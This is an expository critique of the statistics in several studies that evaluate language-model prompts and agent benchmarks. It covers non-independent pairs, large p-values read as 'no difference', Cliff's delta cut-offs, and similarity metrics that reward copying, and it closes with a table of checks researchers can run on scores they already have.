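Lai and Li report their tests unusually well. For each of nine comparisons, they give the mean difference, the rank sum, the raw and Holm-corrected p-values, and the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, which suits the signed-rank test. The brief beat the bare request in all 12 pairs, giving W = 0, a raw p-value of 0.0005 (the smallest possible with 12 pairs), a corrected p-value of 0.0045 and a correlation of 1.00.

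But the 12 pairs come from four editorials, each translated under three versions of the same instruction, so they are not independent. Averaging over the three languages gives four pairs, all in favour of the brief, with an exact p-value of 0.125. The results are strong evidence that the brief did better on these four editorials, but only suggestive evidence that it would do better on others. The paper says that the small number of texts limits how far the results generalize.

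The study could have drawn each of its 12 pairs from a different article without more annotation. Translating 12 editorials with four prompts in a single language would also have produced 48 translations, but the study could not then have addressed the question about prompt language.

Two other studies also have more pairs than separate texts or data sets. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, compared seven prompts for summarising yeast biotechnology abstracts. Their 48 pairs come from eight abstracts and six models. The last column of the table shows the smallest two-sided p-value possible with one pair per text or data set.

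| Study | Pairs in the test | What the pairs come from | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Li | 12 | 4 articles, 3 prompt languages | 0.125 |
| Wu and colleagues | 28 | 5 data sets, 2 to 10 languages each | 0.0625 |
| Jaaouine and King | 48 | 8 abstracts, 6 models | 0.0078 |

Some of these findings would survive a stricter analysis despite these limits. In the multilingual study, averaging the decision trees' gain over translation within each language gives eight gains, one tiny loss and one tie on DeepSeek. The exact p-value is about 0.008, so the gain seems to hold across languages, although the same questions often appear in several languages. Averaging by data set instead gives five positive gains, the strongest result possible with five pairs.

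For the summaries, the stricter analysis could not have found a significant difference. Jaaouine and King made 60 comparisons, so Holm's first threshold would be 0.0008 if all of them belong to one set, far below the smallest p-value that eight abstracts can produce. Their paper's abstract mentions 3,744 data points, but this number counts up to six measures of every summary, some of them against more than one reference text. It is therefore little guide to how the prompts would perform on a new abstract. Treating the models as the unit of analysis would be no better, because there are only six and, judging by their names, five are versions of Llama or Qwen.

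### When a large p-value becomes "adds nothing"

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in languages that hardly anyone uses, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. A solution had to pass all six tests to be counted as correct. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in any of the unusual languages was 11.2%, a gap large enough to be clearly real without a statistical test.

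The comparisons between prompting strategies are less clear. In one strategy, the model is given the error messages from its program and tries again, up to five times. In another, a second model call takes the failed program and its output and generates advice for the next attempt. A signed-rank test on the solved-or-not scores gave p = 0.803, and Sharma and Chopra conclude from this that the advice "adds nothing".

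With such scores, the signed-rank test depends only on the discordant pairs, so the published accuracies are enough to check the result. Each of the five models attempted 400 combinations of problem and language, for a total of 2,000 pairs. The published percentages correspond to 46 solutions with error messages alone and 30 with written advice. Error messages alone did better in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and language and tied in the other 13.

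The exact McNemar p-value for 46 solutions against 30 depends on how many problems both strategies solved. If they had none in common, there would be 76 discordant pairs and p would be about 0.085. If every problem solved with written advice was also solved without it, there would be only 16 discordant pairs, all favoring the strategy without advice, and p would be 0.00003. No amount of overlap gives 0.803. The paper does not specify which pairs went into the test, so the test may have used only some of them.

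Judging by the counts, written advice seems to have done worse, and it used twice as many model calls per attempt. This strengthens the paper's recommendation to use error messages alone. Sharma and Chopra also cite a correlation of 0.94 between the two strategies' results across models and languages. This shows that both strategies do well with the same models and languages, but the correlation would be just as high if one strategy solved a third fewer problems in every case.

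Even a correct test on 2,000 pairs would overstate the evidence, because the pairs come from the same 80 problems, repeated across five languages and five models. The paper also reports that, with the two basic prompts, no model solved any problem beyond the 20 easiest. The pairs from the other 60 problems are ties, so a better analysis would average each easy problem's results over models and languages and compare the strategies on 20 pairs.

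The other test compared prompts with and without three solved examples. It gave p = 0.505, and the paper concludes that examples cannot close the gap to ordinary programming languages. That conclusion is safe, but a confidence interval would support it better than the p-value does. The published percentages correspond to 31 solutions with examples and 26 without, a gain of 0.25 percentage points. If we treat the pairs as independent, the usual 95% interval would run only from about −0.5 to +1.0 points even if the two prompts never solved the same problem, so the gain is tiny next to the 89-point gap.

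The paper gives the average gain as 0.8 points. This matches the gain calculated from only the best model in each language, a method that favours whichever model was lucky. The largest improvement was GPT-5.4's rise from 2 to 7 solved problems in Befunge-98. Eight more runs without examples, at a higher temperature, solved an average of 4 problems, so an unlucky first run may explain part of that rise.

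The translation study has the same difficulty with its prompt languages. Chinese prompts scored 0.13 points lower than Spanish ones over 16 pairs, with a raw p-value of 0.043 and a corrected one of 0.174. Lai and Li conclude that users may write prompts in any of the three languages "without any loss of quality". Yet the rank-biserial correlation was 0.57, so Spanish prompts came out ahead fairly consistently. A loss of 0.13 points may well be too small to matter, but showing this would take a margin chosen in advance and an equivalence test. (The paper's table lists this comparison as "ZH – ES" with a difference of +0.13, although the Chinese prompts had the lower mean. The sign of a difference is worth checking against the averages.)

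### Cliff's delta as the deciding rule

Developers of AI agents that fix software bugs often rerun a whole benchmark after each change, which is expensive. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to choose a small subset of tasks that gives nearly the same success rate as the full set. It compares selection methods rather than prompts, but the statistical problem is the same.

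The study had only six or seven full runs of 500 tasks for two of its three data sets. It therefore created 1,000 artificial test suites of 250 tasks each, all drawn from the same 500, and measured each method's error on every suite. This gave the signed-rank test 1,000 pairs, but two suites share about half their tasks on average, so the pairs are far from independent.

Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap makes the p-values too small and that reporting effect sizes does not correct them. They therefore base their conclusions on Cliff's delta and treat any delta below 0.147 as no difference, whatever the p-value. This precaution is sensible in one respect, because delta does not systematically grow with the number of suites. But the uncertainty in delta still depends on the 500 tasks and the handful of runs, and the rule relies heavily on a conventional cut-off.

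It also matters whether the paper used within-pair or pooled delta. The paper describes delta as counting how often one method beats another "across all paired comparisons", which sounds like the within-pair version. Its clearest example doesn't show which version was used. Choosing tasks in proportion to how often earlier runs had solved them beat random choice on all 1,000 suites, with a delta of 1.000. Within-pair delta must be 1 when one method wins every pair, but pooled delta would probably be about 1 too, because the two sets of errors hardly overlap. With 5% subsets and changing models, the median error was 10.9 percentage points for random choice, while 95% of the errors under the better method were below 8.7.

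The two versions could lead to opposite decisions in closer comparisons, such as when a method lowers the error by a tiny amount on nearly every suite. Grouping tasks by the software project they came from may be such a case, since it reduced the median error from 3.61 to 3.55 points with subsets of 30% and changing agents. The study also averaged each random method over 500 draws per suite, which tends to push within-pair delta away from zero.

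The errors in percentage points are a better guide to the decision than either delta. The paper's own method, which picks the most typical tasks within each group, lowers the average error by 3% to 11% compared with the best simpler method. For subsets of 5% or 10%, that is less than one percentage point. Its main advantage is protection against an unlucky choice of tasks. It always chooses the same tasks from the same history, and its worst error is 38% to 46% lower than that of an unlucky random draw (one at the 95th percentile). A developer worried about a single badly misleading result could reasonably choose it for that reason, even if the typical gain were "negligible".

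### When two tests disagree

Jaaouine and King analyzed every comparison with both the signed-rank test, using Holm's correction, and a 95% bootstrap interval for the median difference, adjusted for bias and skewness. They accepted a result only if it was significant under both. Every result significant under the signed-rank test was also significant under the bootstrap, but 30% of the significant results were significant only under the bootstrap.

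They suggest that the corrected signed-rank test prevented overestimation. The difference may come mostly from the correction. The paper describes no correction for the bootstrap intervals, and among 60 intervals at the 95% level, about three would exclude zero by chance if no prompt had any effect. Holm's procedure starts from a much stricter threshold. To find out whether the two methods really disagree, a researcher would have to apply the same correction to both, or to neither.

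Requiring both is stricter than picking the more favourable result, but it does not protect against an error that the methods share. Both methods treat the 48 pairs as independent and use the same scores.

Those scores may be the larger problem, because the study set out to reduce hallucinations but measured how closely a summary matched the wording and meaning of the original abstract. Some prompts repeated the two sentences of the abstract that seemed most important. To control for the extra length, others repeated two random sentences from the rest of the abstract. The table shows averages over six measures of similarity.

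| Sentences repeated in the prompt | Similarity to the whole abstract | Similarity to the two key sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.363 |
| Two key sentences | 0.632 | 0.411 |
| Two random other sentences | 0.680 | 0.502 |

The control did better than the treatment, even on similarity to the key sentences, which the control had not repeated. This is probably because longer prompts made the models copy more of the text. A summary that copied the whole abstract would get an almost perfect score, while a short and accurate paraphrase would score lower. Jaaouine and King acknowledge that no person checked the summaries and that the repeated sentences differed in length.

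The last column also contradicts one of their hypotheses. They predicted that repeating key sentences would bring summaries closer to those sentences than repeating random ones would. They call this "partially supported" because repeating two key sentences beat the basic prompt on one of the six measures. But their tests compared each kind of repetition only with the basic prompt, which cannot show which kind is better. A direct comparison would have used the same 48 pairs, and the averages favor repeating random sentences.

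### The recurring errors

Researchers could have caught most of these errors without running a model again. For each error, the table gives a check that needs only the scores they already had.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Counting related pairs as independent | 12 pairs from four articles (Lai and Li) | Average within each article and count the pairs that remain |
| Reporting a p-value without its direction | A classifier that lost 17 of 28 comparisons (Wu and colleagues) | Print wins, ties and losses next to the p-value |
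| Reading a large p-value as equality | 46 solutions against 30 (Sharma and Chopra) | Give the numbers of fixes and breaks, with an interval for the gain |
| Letting an average hide opposite effects, which the study itself caught | Deeper but less clear answers (Xiao and colleagues) | Report each quality separately |
| Deciding by a conventional cut-off for delta | "Negligible" treated as no difference (Ayyad and colleagues) | Name the version of delta and set a threshold in points |
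| Testing a different comparison from the one claimed | Key and random sentences each compared with a baseline (Jaaouine and King) | Test the two prompts against each other |
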